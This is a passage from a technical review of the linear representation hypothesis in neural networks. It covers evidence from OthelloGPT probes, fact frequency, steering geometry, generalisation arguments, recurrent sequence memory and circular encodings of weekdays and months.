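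This is the loss for a small classification problem with two points. If the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent is known to turn v towards the direction that separates the points by the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts and not on the pair of words, so the differences for all male and female pairs end up parallel. Jiang and colleagues prove a similar result for context and word vectors that change together, provided they start at right angles and with equal lengths.

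In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them, the average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentence aligned better with the matching word direction than with unrelated ones, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of language and to concepts that may span more than one dimension.

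*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem. Under certain conditions, if several models assign the same probabilities to text, such linear properties hold in all of them or in none. Linearity would then depend on what a model has learned to predict rather than on chance differences between training runs, which fits the view that linearity is a fact about networks. But the account by Jiang and colleagues has no hidden layers. It represents each context and each word by a vector that training can adjust freely.

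### The Othello network

A network trained on a board game gives some of the best evidence that networks encode features linearly in hidden layers. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs changes their colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, to continue a sequence of moves with a legal one, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Non-linear probes could still recover the position of the discs from its activations, but linear probes did poorly, so the encoding looked clearly non-linear.

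Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tried again with different labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Their probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. The table gives the share of squares that each probe classified correctly in four of the network's eight layers.

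| Probe | 1st layer | 3rd layer | 5th layer | 7th layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 93.3% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game would score 61.8%. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

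The gap between the two sets of labels arises because a disc's colour is the XNOR of two other features, whether the disc is mine and whether black is about to move. A disc is black if it is mine and black is about to move, or if it is yours and white is about to move. A linear probe can't compute XNOR, even if it can read both features.

The network also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations in 1,000 positions to flip the owner of a disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.10 errors per position on average, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged. An earlier method, which edits the activations step by step using a non-linear probe, gave 0.12. The board does not account for everything the network does, though. Late in the game, the network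 often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board.

Supporters of the hypothesis see this as an apparent counterexample that disappeared once somebody looked for the right feature. But they could answer any counterexample this way, because when a linear probe fails, one can always suppose that the network encodes some other feature linearly. Nanda and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could say that the neuron represents distance non-linearly or that it represents squared distance linearly, and they suggest that what counts as a natural feature may be subjective.

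The new labels in Othello have independent support. The rules treat the two colours alike, so whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are mine and which are yours. Some parts of the network also attend only to one player's moves. Without such support, if we redefine a feature until a linear probe works, we learn more about the definition than about the network.

### Facts that a model encodes linearly, and facts that it doesn't

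Even within one model, some relations are close to linear and others are not. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they used eight examples to fit a single linear approximation,

o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the hidden state for the subject (Miles Davis) in a middle layer and o is the state in the last layer from which the model predicts the object (trumpet). To test the approximation, they used it to edit the subject's hidden state so that the model would name another musician's instrument. They call the share of successful edits causality.

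Causality correlated strongly (0.82) with how often a subject and its object occurred together in the training data of the OLMo models, which is public. Causality was usually above 90% once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J, which is about the same size, and 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It made no difference when in training the pairs occurred. A statistical model fitted on OLMo could also estimate how often a name appeared in GPT-J's training data from measurements of linearity in GPT-J, and its estimates were within a factor of ten in 65% of cases.

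Facts that were rare in the training data behaved differently. For example, stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but causality for this relation was only 44%. The model evidently recalls these facts in a way that one linear map for the whole relation doesn't capture, and Merullo and colleagues leave open what it is.

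This result is a correlation across a few dozen relations in three models, and nobody changed the training data to see whether linearity changed with it. It also concerns a linear relation between two layers, which is not quite the same as a feature having its own direction in one layer. Still, the strong version of the hypothesis would need an explanation for why a model can state a fact correctly and fail this test.

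### From evidence to method

The evidence as a whole makes it reasonable to try a linear map first, but many researchers rely on the hypothesis for more than that. Lee and colleagues classified papers that mention the hypothesis, and the largest group cites it to justify linear probes, steering vectors and similar tools without testing or deriving it.

The theorems concern a network's last layer, so they can't support most of this work. Park and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both start from the dot product that turns the last layer's output into probabilities, and Park and colleagues state that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers. Yet linear probes and steering tend to work best in the middle of a network. Lee and colleagues cite a study of features such as truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy in which both methods worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. They add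 that researchers have found non-linear encodings most often in the last layer, where the theory predicts linearity, and they list this mismatch as an open problem. The readout argument applies to middle layers, but no theorem supports it.

Evidence about one feature also doesn't carry over to another. Merullo and colleagues found linear relations for some facts but not for others in the same model. Studies can also use the same name for different features. Lee and colleagues note that Park and colleagues used "gender" for pairs such as *king* and *queen*, while another study used it for gender bias in sentences about nurses. New models also keep replacing the ones that researchers have tested.

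Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is often used as a slogan that no result can refute, or in Wolfgang Pauli's phrase, "not even wrong". They propose tying each claim to one model, layer, feature and dataset. One could then test, and possibly refute, the claim that OthelloGPT's fifth layer linearly encodes which discs are "mine" in randomly generated legal games, and that the network uses this encoding to choose moves. If such a claim were refuted, the observations in papers that relied on it would still stand, but the papers' reason for using linear tools would be gone, and a non-linear method might have revealed more.

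A claim this specific is testable, but researchers can no longer use it to choose a map in advance. They can know that a given layer encodes a feature linearly only after fitting a linear map there and finding that it works. The claim therefore gives no reason to use only linear maps where they fail. A rule that predicts linearity before anyone fits a map would help. The frequency thresholds are the closest to such a rule, but they cover only factual relations and come from three models.

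### A family of claims

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that naming the feature and the layer is still not enough, because "linear" covers several claims. A feature might be a displacement added to the activations, a probe that reads them, one term in a weighted sum of many features, or a whole subspace. Displacements and probes behave differently when the coordinates change, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable because both are lists of d numbers.

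Suppose that in a layer with two neurons, the steering vector and the probe for some feature are both (1, 1). If we multiply the first neuron's activation by 10 and divide the weights that read it by 10, the network computes exactly the same function. But to have the same effect as before, the steering vector must become (10, 1) and the probe must become (0.1, 1), which are 79 degrees apart. The similarity between the two vectors therefore depends on the coordinates, not on what the network computes. Yao and colleagues want researchers to state which group of transformations (a collection that can be combined and undone) they regard as mere changes of description.

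Transformers compare pieces of text through dot products between "query" and "key" vectors. In the standard design, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves these dot products unchanged. The angles between keys can change, however, so they can't be a property of the function that the model computes.

A well-known finding about refusal shows how a study can shift between claims. Arditi and colleagues took the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts. In one intervention they added this vector at its full length, and in another they removed its direction from the activations, for which its length is irrelevant. Both interventions worked, but according to Yao and colleagues, neither result establishes that a single direction controls refusal, because the two interventions treat the vector as different mathematical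 objects.

One could object that the angles and lengths in a particular trained network are real facts about that network. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that drawing a more general conclusion requires showing that the same geometry appears in other training runs, which researchers rarely do.

An accurate linear probe doesn't show that a rotation will work for DAS. With the earlier encoding h = (b₁ + b₂, b₂), linear probes can read both variables perfectly, but no rotation can separate them.

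## The view that linear maps are justified by what they predict about new inputs

The linear representation hypothesis gives researchers little help in choosing a map beforehand. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest another reason to prefer linear maps: an algorithm found through one may better predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

### The argument

The argument has five premises:

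1. Researchers observe only a small sample of what a network does.
2. A good explanation of the network predicts the rest.
3. An algorithm predicts the rest only if the network takes up new inputs into the same variables as the old ones.
4. The network is likely to do this only if it encodes those variables in terms native to the way it works.
5. Linear encodings are often native.

If all five are true, a researcher who finds an algorithm through a linear map has some reason to expect it to hold for new inputs.

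More testing would not remove the problem in the first premise. Even a familiar task such as summarising text has no complete list of instances, and often no precise definition, so nobody could check every case. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that we may also want to predict what a network will do after further training. This is harder because training changes the network, and they think it requires knowing how the network learns.

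The argument depends mostly on its last two premises. According to the paper, there is little hope of predicting new cases from an encoding that is too foreign to the way the system works, whereas a native encoding is probably a good guide. But the paper doesn't define "native", and it never explicitly states the fifth premise. In support, it notes that a rotation was enough to find the equality algorithm in a trained network, and that many studies have used linear maps to locate variables in language models. As the paper says, those studies assumed linearity from the start, so they show that linear maps often succeed, but not that other maps would have done worse.

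### Shapes, faces and arrows

Suppose a child reliably gives the correct "yes" or "no" answer in the hierarchical equality task with two shapes and two faces. A psychologist proposes that the child uses the algorithm that computes B₁ (whether the shapes match) and B₂ (whether the faces match).

The psychologist now replaces the faces with arrows. If the child can tell up from down, the psychologist can use the algorithm to predict the child's answer to every new problem before the child has seen any arrows. For two diamonds followed by an up arrow and a down arrow, B₁ should be 1 and B₂ should be 0, so the child should say "no".

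The prediction depends not only on the algorithm but also on the assumption that arrows will set B₂ the way faces did. If the child fails with arrows, Geiger, Harding and Icard would conclude that the original test missed the ability it was supposed to measure, and that B₂ represented, at best, sameness within some limited domain. Researchers who use DAS run the same risk, because a variable located with one narrow set of inputs may not exist for others. The paper cites one encouraging study, however, in which variables that Huang and colleagues found with linear maps helped predict how language models handled unusual versions of a task.

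The earlier circuit that stores only D₁ (whether the first pair matches) and D₂ (the final answer) helps show why the encoding could matter. If the arrows supply the third and fourth inputs, with 1 for up and 0 for down, this circuit does as well as one with B₁ and B₂, because both compute the same answer from the same inputs. The two circuits differ when the arrows arrive another way, for example if another part of the system compares them and passes on only "same" or "different". The circuit with B₁ and B₂ can store that result in B₂ and finish the problem, but the circuit with D₁ and D₂ has no variable for it.

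A researcher could still calculate B₂ for the second circuit by checking whether D₁ equals D₂. But D₂ is the circuit's answer, so if D₁ is right, the calculated B₂ is right exactly when the answer is. The calculation gives no reason to expect a correct answer before the circuit has produced one.

In this example, a native variable is one that new inputs can set and that later steps use. This definition does not involve linearity.

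### How tentative the claim is

Geiger, Harding and Icard write only that a focus on linear maps can "perhaps be partly motivated" by this argument. They add that researchers will probably also have to deal with more complex geometries, in brains as well as in networks, and that the right restriction may differ markedly between biological and artificial systems and between sets of tasks. Neuroscientists commonly fit linear maps between brain recordings and computer models. They note that some critics of this practice think arbitrary linear maps allow too much, while others think linearity is needlessly strict.

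The argument also leaves their permissive definition of implementation unchanged. If a non-linear map predicted some network's behaviour better than a linear one, they could recommend the non-linear map for that network. This makes the position easy to defend, but it also means linear maps must be justified separately for each kind of system.

### Shea's condition

The paper finds some support in the philosopher Nicholas Shea's *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), which it cites for the view that we should credit a network with a representation only if that representation plays a pivotal role in how the network generalises. Shea had already worked out such a view in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), for small networks that classify samples.

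Shea's method is to run the training samples through the trained network again, record the hidden layer's activations for each, and group nearby points into clusters. A cluster represents a property if four conditions hold: the network correctly classifies new samples whose encodings differ from those in training; the new samples fall into the same clusters as the training samples; they do so because the new and training samples share a property; and that property is relevant to the task. Without a shared property, the network's success on new samples would be a coincidence.

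Shea gives the example of a network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, a story that comes second-hand because the researchers never published it. The network did well on the original photographs but failed badly on a new batch. The original pictures of tanks had been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the difference in light. By contrast, the hidden layer of NETtalk, a network that learned to classify text by its sounds, separated vowels from consonants, a distinction that helps with the task.

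Testing the tank network on more photographs from the original batch would not have revealed that it relied on the light. The network would have classified them correctly, and they would have fallen into the existing clusters because of their shared lighting. Only the condition that the shared property be relevant to the task rules this case out, and researchers cannot apply that condition unless they already know which property the clusters track. New inputs are therefore informative only if they separate properties that happened to occur together in training.

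Geiger, Harding and Icard call Shea's restriction sensible, at least when the aim is to predict unseen cases of a wide-ranging task. This supports connecting variables to new inputs. But Shea's clusters depend on which points are near each other, and they need not lie along a direction.

### Compression

A second argument for this view is based on description length. With 20 objects, the hierarchical equality task has 20⁴ = 160,000 possible inputs, and a network could in principle memorise an answer for each. With 40 objects, the table of answers would be sixteen times as long, but the rule "compare each pair, then compare the results" would stay the same length. The rule also covers objects that are missing from the table. A learner that prefers short descriptions of its data will therefore tend to choose solutions that generalise.

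Researchers also look for short, general algorithms when explaining how a network solves a task. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this is not a coincidence, because a learner facing a hard problem may rely on much the same principles as a person trying to describe the problem briefly. They cite work in which both people and neural networks learned in ways consistent with a preference for short descriptions. They also cite suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise at about the time an algorithm gradually replaces memorised answers in their hidden layers.

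The same preference can help when the match between network and algorithm is imperfect. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm with a special clause for that pair would fit better. But the simpler algorithm may be more useful for prediction, and it lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair.

All this supports looking for short algorithms, but not looking for them with linear maps, since a network could run a short algorithm on variables it encodes non-linearly. In an earlier blog post, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Beren Millidge (2023) suggested several possible reasons why networks might be nearly linear inside, one of which would connect the two. Millidge proposed that linear representations are good for both generalisation and compression, and that this matters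 more when a network is too small to fit a large, varied dataset closely. Millidge labelled the post "pretty speculative".

One commenter tried to explain why linearity would help. Suppose interference from other features changes the reading of a feature from z to z + e. If the next step uses this reading linearly, it is off by e. If it uses the square, it is off by

(z + e)² − z² = 2ze + e²

so the same interference does more damage when the feature is strong. Another comment connected this with memorisation. A network that memorises can shape non-linear boundaries around individual data points to keep interference down, but one that has to treat many different inputs alike cannot, and has to put up with the interference.

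This is a plausible reason for a network that generalises to prefer linear encodings, but nobody in the discussion had a proof. Millidge also listed another possible explanation, that people can only recognise linear features and so overlook the rest. Another commenter suspected that researchers' familiarity with linear algebra makes every problem look suited to it.

### Two claims about generalisation

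Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- **(a) The claim about maps:** a linear map that a researcher has found keeps working on new inputs.
- **(b) The claim about networks:** a network that encodes a feature linearly generalises better itself.

The tank network shows how a linear map can generalise well even when the network does not. Suppose one direction in its hidden layer encoded brightness. A linear map to that direction could measure brightness correctly in every new photograph, and a researcher could use it to predict the network's mistakes. The map would generalise because it had captured what the network was doing, even though that was the wrong thing to do. A network can also handle new inputs well while a map fails on them, if a researcher fitted the map to too narrow a set of examples.

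Geiger, Harding and Icard need the claim about maps, because they want to predict a network's behaviour whether or not that behaviour is correct. Millidge's post concerns the claim about networks. If that claim were true, it would help their argument indirectly, because networks that perform well on new inputs would tend to have the kind of encoding that linear maps can find.

To test the claim about maps, a researcher should fit a linear map and a non-linear map to the same set of inputs, freeze both, and compare them on systematically different inputs. The test should use interventions and include inputs that the network gets wrong, where a good map would show a variable taking the wrong value.

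Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran part of such a test in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They drew scenes of people and animals in two visual styles and trained linear probes to read the figures' positions from DINOv3, a pretrained vision model. The correlation between predicted and true positions averaged 0.91 within a style but fell to 0.65 when they applied the probes to the other style. For a copy of the model with random weights, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The two drops were about the same size, but the trained model kept 71% of its original correlation and the random one only 45%.

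The correlation mostly shows that the probe's direction carried over, because it ignores errors of scale and Kutluozen and colleagues had centred the activations separately for each style. Once they also rescaled the probe's output using half of the images in the new style, the probe explained 16% of the variation in positions when transferred one way and 31% the other way. Without rescaling, its predictions were far worse than always guessing the average. A researcher with no labelled examples in the new style would therefore have had a useful direction but no usable estimates of position. The test also included no interventions, and without a non-linear probe for comparison, it can't show whether linear maps carry over better than others.

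To test the claim about networks, a researcher should compare networks that do equally well on familiar inputs but differ in how linearly they encode a feature, and measure how well the networks themselves do on new inputs. Ideally, the researcher would change the linearity directly during training. Otherwise something else, such as more varied data, might cause both the linear encoding and the better performance.

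Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, made a similar comparison using other geometric measures. They trained image classifiers with five kinds of architecture and many different settings. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on familiar classes could differ markedly on new ones, and those whose activations for each familiar class took up fewer effective dimensions tended to do worse. The pattern also appeared in 20 published architectures, each available with older and newer weights. The newer weights were more accurate on the original classes, but the older weights did better on new data when they had higher effective dimension and a higher score on a related measure called utility.

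In the formula that Chou and colleagues use, fewer dimensions make classes easier to separate with a linear boundary, other things being equal. So a network can make familiar classes easier to separate linearly and become worse at handling new ones. This counts against the idea that tidier activations always mean better generalisation. It doesn't contradict the compression argument, which is about the length of an algorithm's description, not the size of a cloud of activations.

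Linearity may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a network generalises beyond its training data only if its representation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. Its example is networks built from piecewise-linear functions, which continue in a straight line beyond the outermost region and so can't follow a curved target. On this view, linear encoding helps only where it matches the structure of the problem. Generalising to new combinations of familiar features may be such a case, since *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that this requires more than readable features and that a linear arrangement is enough.

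Neither claim requires the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. The claim about maps concerns features for which someone has found a linear map, and it could be true even if many other features were encoded non-linearly. The claim about networks compares networks that encode a feature linearly with networks that don't, which would be impossible if every network encoded every feature linearly.

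### From native to linear

The weakest premise is that linear encodings are often native. Even if it is true, it gives researchers a reason to trust a linear map that works, but not to reject a non-linear one. To justify using only linear maps, they would need the converse, that native encodings are usually linear.

The best argument for the premise is that the next layer can easily use a feature that lies along a direction. Whether an encoding is good depends on what uses it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with a network that learns sin(x) from values of x between −π and π. If the network receives only x, nothing guarantees that it will continue the wave correctly outside that range. If it receives sin(x) and cos(x), the target is a weighted sum of its inputs for every x. But these are the right inputs only because the model is biased towards linear combinations.

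However, a linear map can succeed even when the network has no native representation of the variable being read. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, linear probes could read two hidden variables almost perfectly from a network with random weights once it had about 100 neurons. The network hadn't been trained to use these variables, but it computed so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them came close to each variable. Interventions are a stronger test, but *Parasite Features* reports linear maps that passed intervention tests on new examples by joining two directions that the network doesn't connect.

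Kutluozen and colleagues propose also predicting the activations from the variables, to measure how much of the variation in the activations is a linear function of the variables. In a simulated network with 1,024 neurons, the share was about 20% with random weights, 78% after ordinary training and 99% after training that penalised large weights, although probes worked perfectly on both trained networks. For DINOv3, the share was 18%, against 2% with random weights. Training had evidently made positions more prominent in the activations, but most of the variation came from something else.

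The authors expect directions that score poorly on such measures to work on familiar inputs but less well on new ones. This is roughly a testable form of the premise that only native encodings carry over, but researchers haven't yet tested it for interventions. Prominence is also an imperfect measure of what is native. Rescaling a neuron, as in the example about steering vectors and probes, changes how much of the variation it accounts for but not what the network computes. A network could also rely on a direction that varies little, by applying large weights to it.

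The converse is just as hard to establish. Shea takes nearness to be the structure native to a network, because the next layer treats nearby points similarly whatever its weights are. But once training has fixed the weights, that layer also treats distant points identically if they have the same projection onto each of its weight vectors. This favours linear structure, but only relative to that layer. In the circuit with D₁ and D₂, for example, the two states in which the second pair matches could form separate clusters, even though no single direction separates them from the other states.

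Curved encodings make the problem more concrete. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues including Geiger gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages, then drew another curve through the model's output probabilities. They did the same for months, letters and ages. They then compared distances between answers along the output curve with two kinds of distance in the activations.

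| Task | Correlation using distances along the activation curve | Correlation using straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering gave similar results. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activations along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving them in a straight line instead made probability jump between days that are not adjacent. In these tasks, the curve predicts the model's response to activations between the familiar ones better than the straight line does.

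This is stronger evidence against steering with a fixed vector than against linear alignment maps. The researchers fitted their curves inside a 64-dimensional linear subspace, which a linear map can isolate. An interchange intervention on that subspace would replace one point on the curve with another, without passing through the space between them. A linear map can therefore locate a variable whose values lie on a curve, as long as the researcher doesn't assume that points on the straight line between two values represent anything in the network.

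## The view that linear maps miss what networks encode

When a search with linear maps fails to find a variable, the researcher can't tell whether the network lacks it or encodes it nonlinearly. Critics of the linear restriction argue that networks encode some variables nonlinearly, and that the field could easily overlook them because most of its tools find only directions and subspaces.

### A memory in layers

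The clearest example comes from *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, in which Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. These networks read one symbol at a time and update a single hidden state after each one. They repeat the sequence using only the final hidden state from reading, so that state must contain the whole sequence. Networks with between 48 and 1,024 neurons all learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake.

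Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace. They searched for these subspaces with a version of DAS that also learned how many coordinates each position occupies. When that failed for the smaller networks, they tried a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and finally a layered encoding. The table shows how often the network produced the intended sequence after each kind of intervention.

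| Assumed encoding | 48 neurons | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Layers of different sizes | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The idea for the third row came from looking at the networks' gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the hidden state. In a large network, different neurons' gates shut sharply at different positions, so each position gets neurons of its own. In a 64-neuron network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered the state on a smaller scale than the one before:

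h = s₁E(first symbol) + s₂E(second symbol) + s₃E(third symbol) + …, with s₁ > s₂ > s₃ > …

Here E gives each symbol a single vector, whatever its position. The symbol determines the direction of its contribution, and its position determines the size.

Decimal digits work in much the same way. Suppose a single neuron stores the digits 3 and 7 as 3.7. The network can output the 3 and subtract it, which leaves 0.7, where the 7 is now the largest part. But no linear function of the stored number gives the second digit. A linear function that gives 7 for both 3.7 and 8.7 is constant, so it can't give 2 for 3.2. The recurrent networks can subtract each symbol because they receive their own previous output as the next input.

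Csordás and colleagues tried to replace one symbol with another at position j by adding sⱼ(E(new) − E(old)) to the hidden state, after learning the vectors E and the scales sⱼ from examples. In the 64-neuron networks this worked 87% of the time, but only 21% of the time without a learned rate of decay from one position to the next. Probes that read all positions at once also failed on these networks, even when they were non-linear, whereas a probe that removed one symbol at a time was almost perfect.

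The failure of DAS doesn't seem to come from a flaw in the method, because DAS found the linear subspaces that networks of the same size learned to use when they did not receive their own outputs as inputs. Small networks probably differ from large ones because they lack room to give every combination of symbol and position its own direction. That would take 270 directions, while the layered encoding needs only 30.

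The layered intervention also works on the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show which encoding a network uses. The argument also depends on the linear searches failing. Even then, the encoding is linear in one respect, because the hidden state is a weighted sum of symbol vectors and the intervention changes a symbol by adding a vector. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the small networks represent the symbols linearly but do not make them linearly accessible. A researcher could therefore steer such a network by adding fixed vectors, even after failing to find a separate subspace to swap for each position.

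Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that this memory is only good for reading a sequence in order or in reverse. They did not test any large language models, but they suspect that these models face similar pressure to save space, because the models have far more features than neurons.

### Days on a circle

The best-known examples in pretrained language models are circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, to find circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to add days and months. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the test as replacing the model's own representation with a point on the circle.

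A small example shows what a linear map can and can't do with such a circle. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). In a real layer, these two coordinates would describe a plane in a space with thousands of dimensions. A rotation can isolate that plane, and copying both coordinates from a Thursday input into a Monday input turns Monday into Thursday. DAS would work perfectly here if the researcher gave the variable two coordinates.

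Averages don't work, however. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is near the centre of the circle and at a similar distance from all seven days. Steering vectors don't work either. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday, (−0.38, 0.78), to Friday gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is outside the circle and nearest to Thursday rather than Saturday. A rotation of about 51 degrees, which is a linear map, moves every day forward by one, but adding a fixed vector can't do this.

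So "non-linear" can mean either that no linear subspace holds the variable separately from the others, as in the layered memory, or that a subspace does but the variable's values lie on a curve in it, as with the days. A linear alignment map fails only in the first case. It still works in the second, although steering with a fixed vector fails there.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's spiral belongs with the circles. Lee and colleagues list it as a counterexample in three pretrained models, GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which use it for the numbers in two-digit addition. A spiral combines a circle with a line. In a simple version, the number n would have the coordinates

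(cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cn)

so that the angle gives the last digit and the height, with c as a constant, gives the overall size. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their spiral much as Engels and colleagues tested the circles, by writing points on it into the model. A linear map could isolate these three coordinates too, but a search limited to one direction would find at most the height and would miss the last digit.

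One reason a network might want a circle is that angles make it easy to add and wrap around. If a and b are two angles, then

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

The network has to multiply coordinates to use this formula, so the computation is non-linear even though a linear map can read every quantity in it.

### Why training data would produce curves

Geiger, Harding and Icard expect researchers to need more complex geometries, and they cite two papers from 2026 in support. In one of them, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues explain where the curves come from, starting with how often words appear near each other. January appears more often with February than with August, and in general the rate at which two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

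Word embeddings learn from exactly these statistics. To a good approximation, the dot product of two word vectors reproduces how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. If that quantity depends only on the gap, then in the table for all twelve months each row is the row above shifted by one place. Tables of this kind always break down into waves, so month x gets the coordinates

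(a₁cos(2πx/12), a₁sin(2πx/12), a₂cos(4πx/12), a₂sin(4πx/12), …)

The sizes a₁, a₂ and so on shrink as the waves get faster. The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the later ones add ripples to it. Years do not wrap around, so for them the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples.

Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. The months stayed in a circle even after the researchers deleted all the statistics on how often months occur together, because seasonal words such as "ski" still link the months indirectly. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that produces the circle of fifths.

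The theory suggests that curved encodings are normal for anything with an order or a cycle, not only weekdays. But it also explains why linear probes work on them. Adding up waves of different frequencies can approximate a straight line, so a weighted sum of the coordinates can recover the year of an event or the latitude of a city, and the error falls as the probe uses more coordinates. The proofs cover only word embeddings. For language models, Karkada and colleagues show that the shapes match but do not prove why.

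### Interventions along the curve

The other paper is the study by Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered Llama 3.1 8B along fitted curves and along straight lines. They also measured how natural the results were. At each step of a path, they compared the model's output probabilities p with the nearest point q on the curve through its ordinary outputs, using the distance

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

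which is zero when the two are identical. Added up along the path, this came to 0.34 for weekdays when they followed the curve and 0.93 when they went straight. For ages it was 5.21 and 13.49. Across the four tasks, the straight paths were on average 2.8 times as far from natural outputs.

They then worked backwards, choosing a path through the model's ordinary outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The search did not use the curve in the activations. For weekdays, the result still followed that curve fairly closely, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages the fit was poorer, at 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for a straight line. A curve fitted through seven averages is only a guess about what lies between them, and the search gives some independent evidence about those gaps.

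The contrast was starkest in a small network the researchers trained to predict video of a car in a valley. Its activations for the car's position lie on a curve that folds back on itself, so positions far apart in the valley can have similar activations. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances in the output, while straight-line distances correlated at 0.06. Steering in a straight line produced frames where the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous.

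Other work supports this view. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steers a language model's bell-shaped predictions from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. When the steering follows a straight line, the predictions become far too spread out by the time the mean reaches 500, but they keep their shape when it follows the curve in the model's activations. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that curved steering helps most where the activations are most curved.

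Wurgaft and colleagues point out that in all their experiments the variable they steered was also the answer. Testing a hypothesised algorithm requires changing an intermediate quantity that the model goes on to use, and none of the experiments did this. The language-model results for weekdays and ages also come from layer 28 of 32, after which little computation remains.

### Seven points or a ring

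The effect of steering depends on the layer. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted the same kind of curve to the weekdays but steered at layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved around the ring in equal steps, the model's output barely changed near each day, then changed quickly between days. The output changed much more smoothly when they steered at layer 28. They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to sit in a circle.

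If the ring were continuous, something should occupy the gaps between days, most naturally time of day, with late Monday slightly closer to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had reported such shifts. Gupta and colleagues found them too, but they were at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

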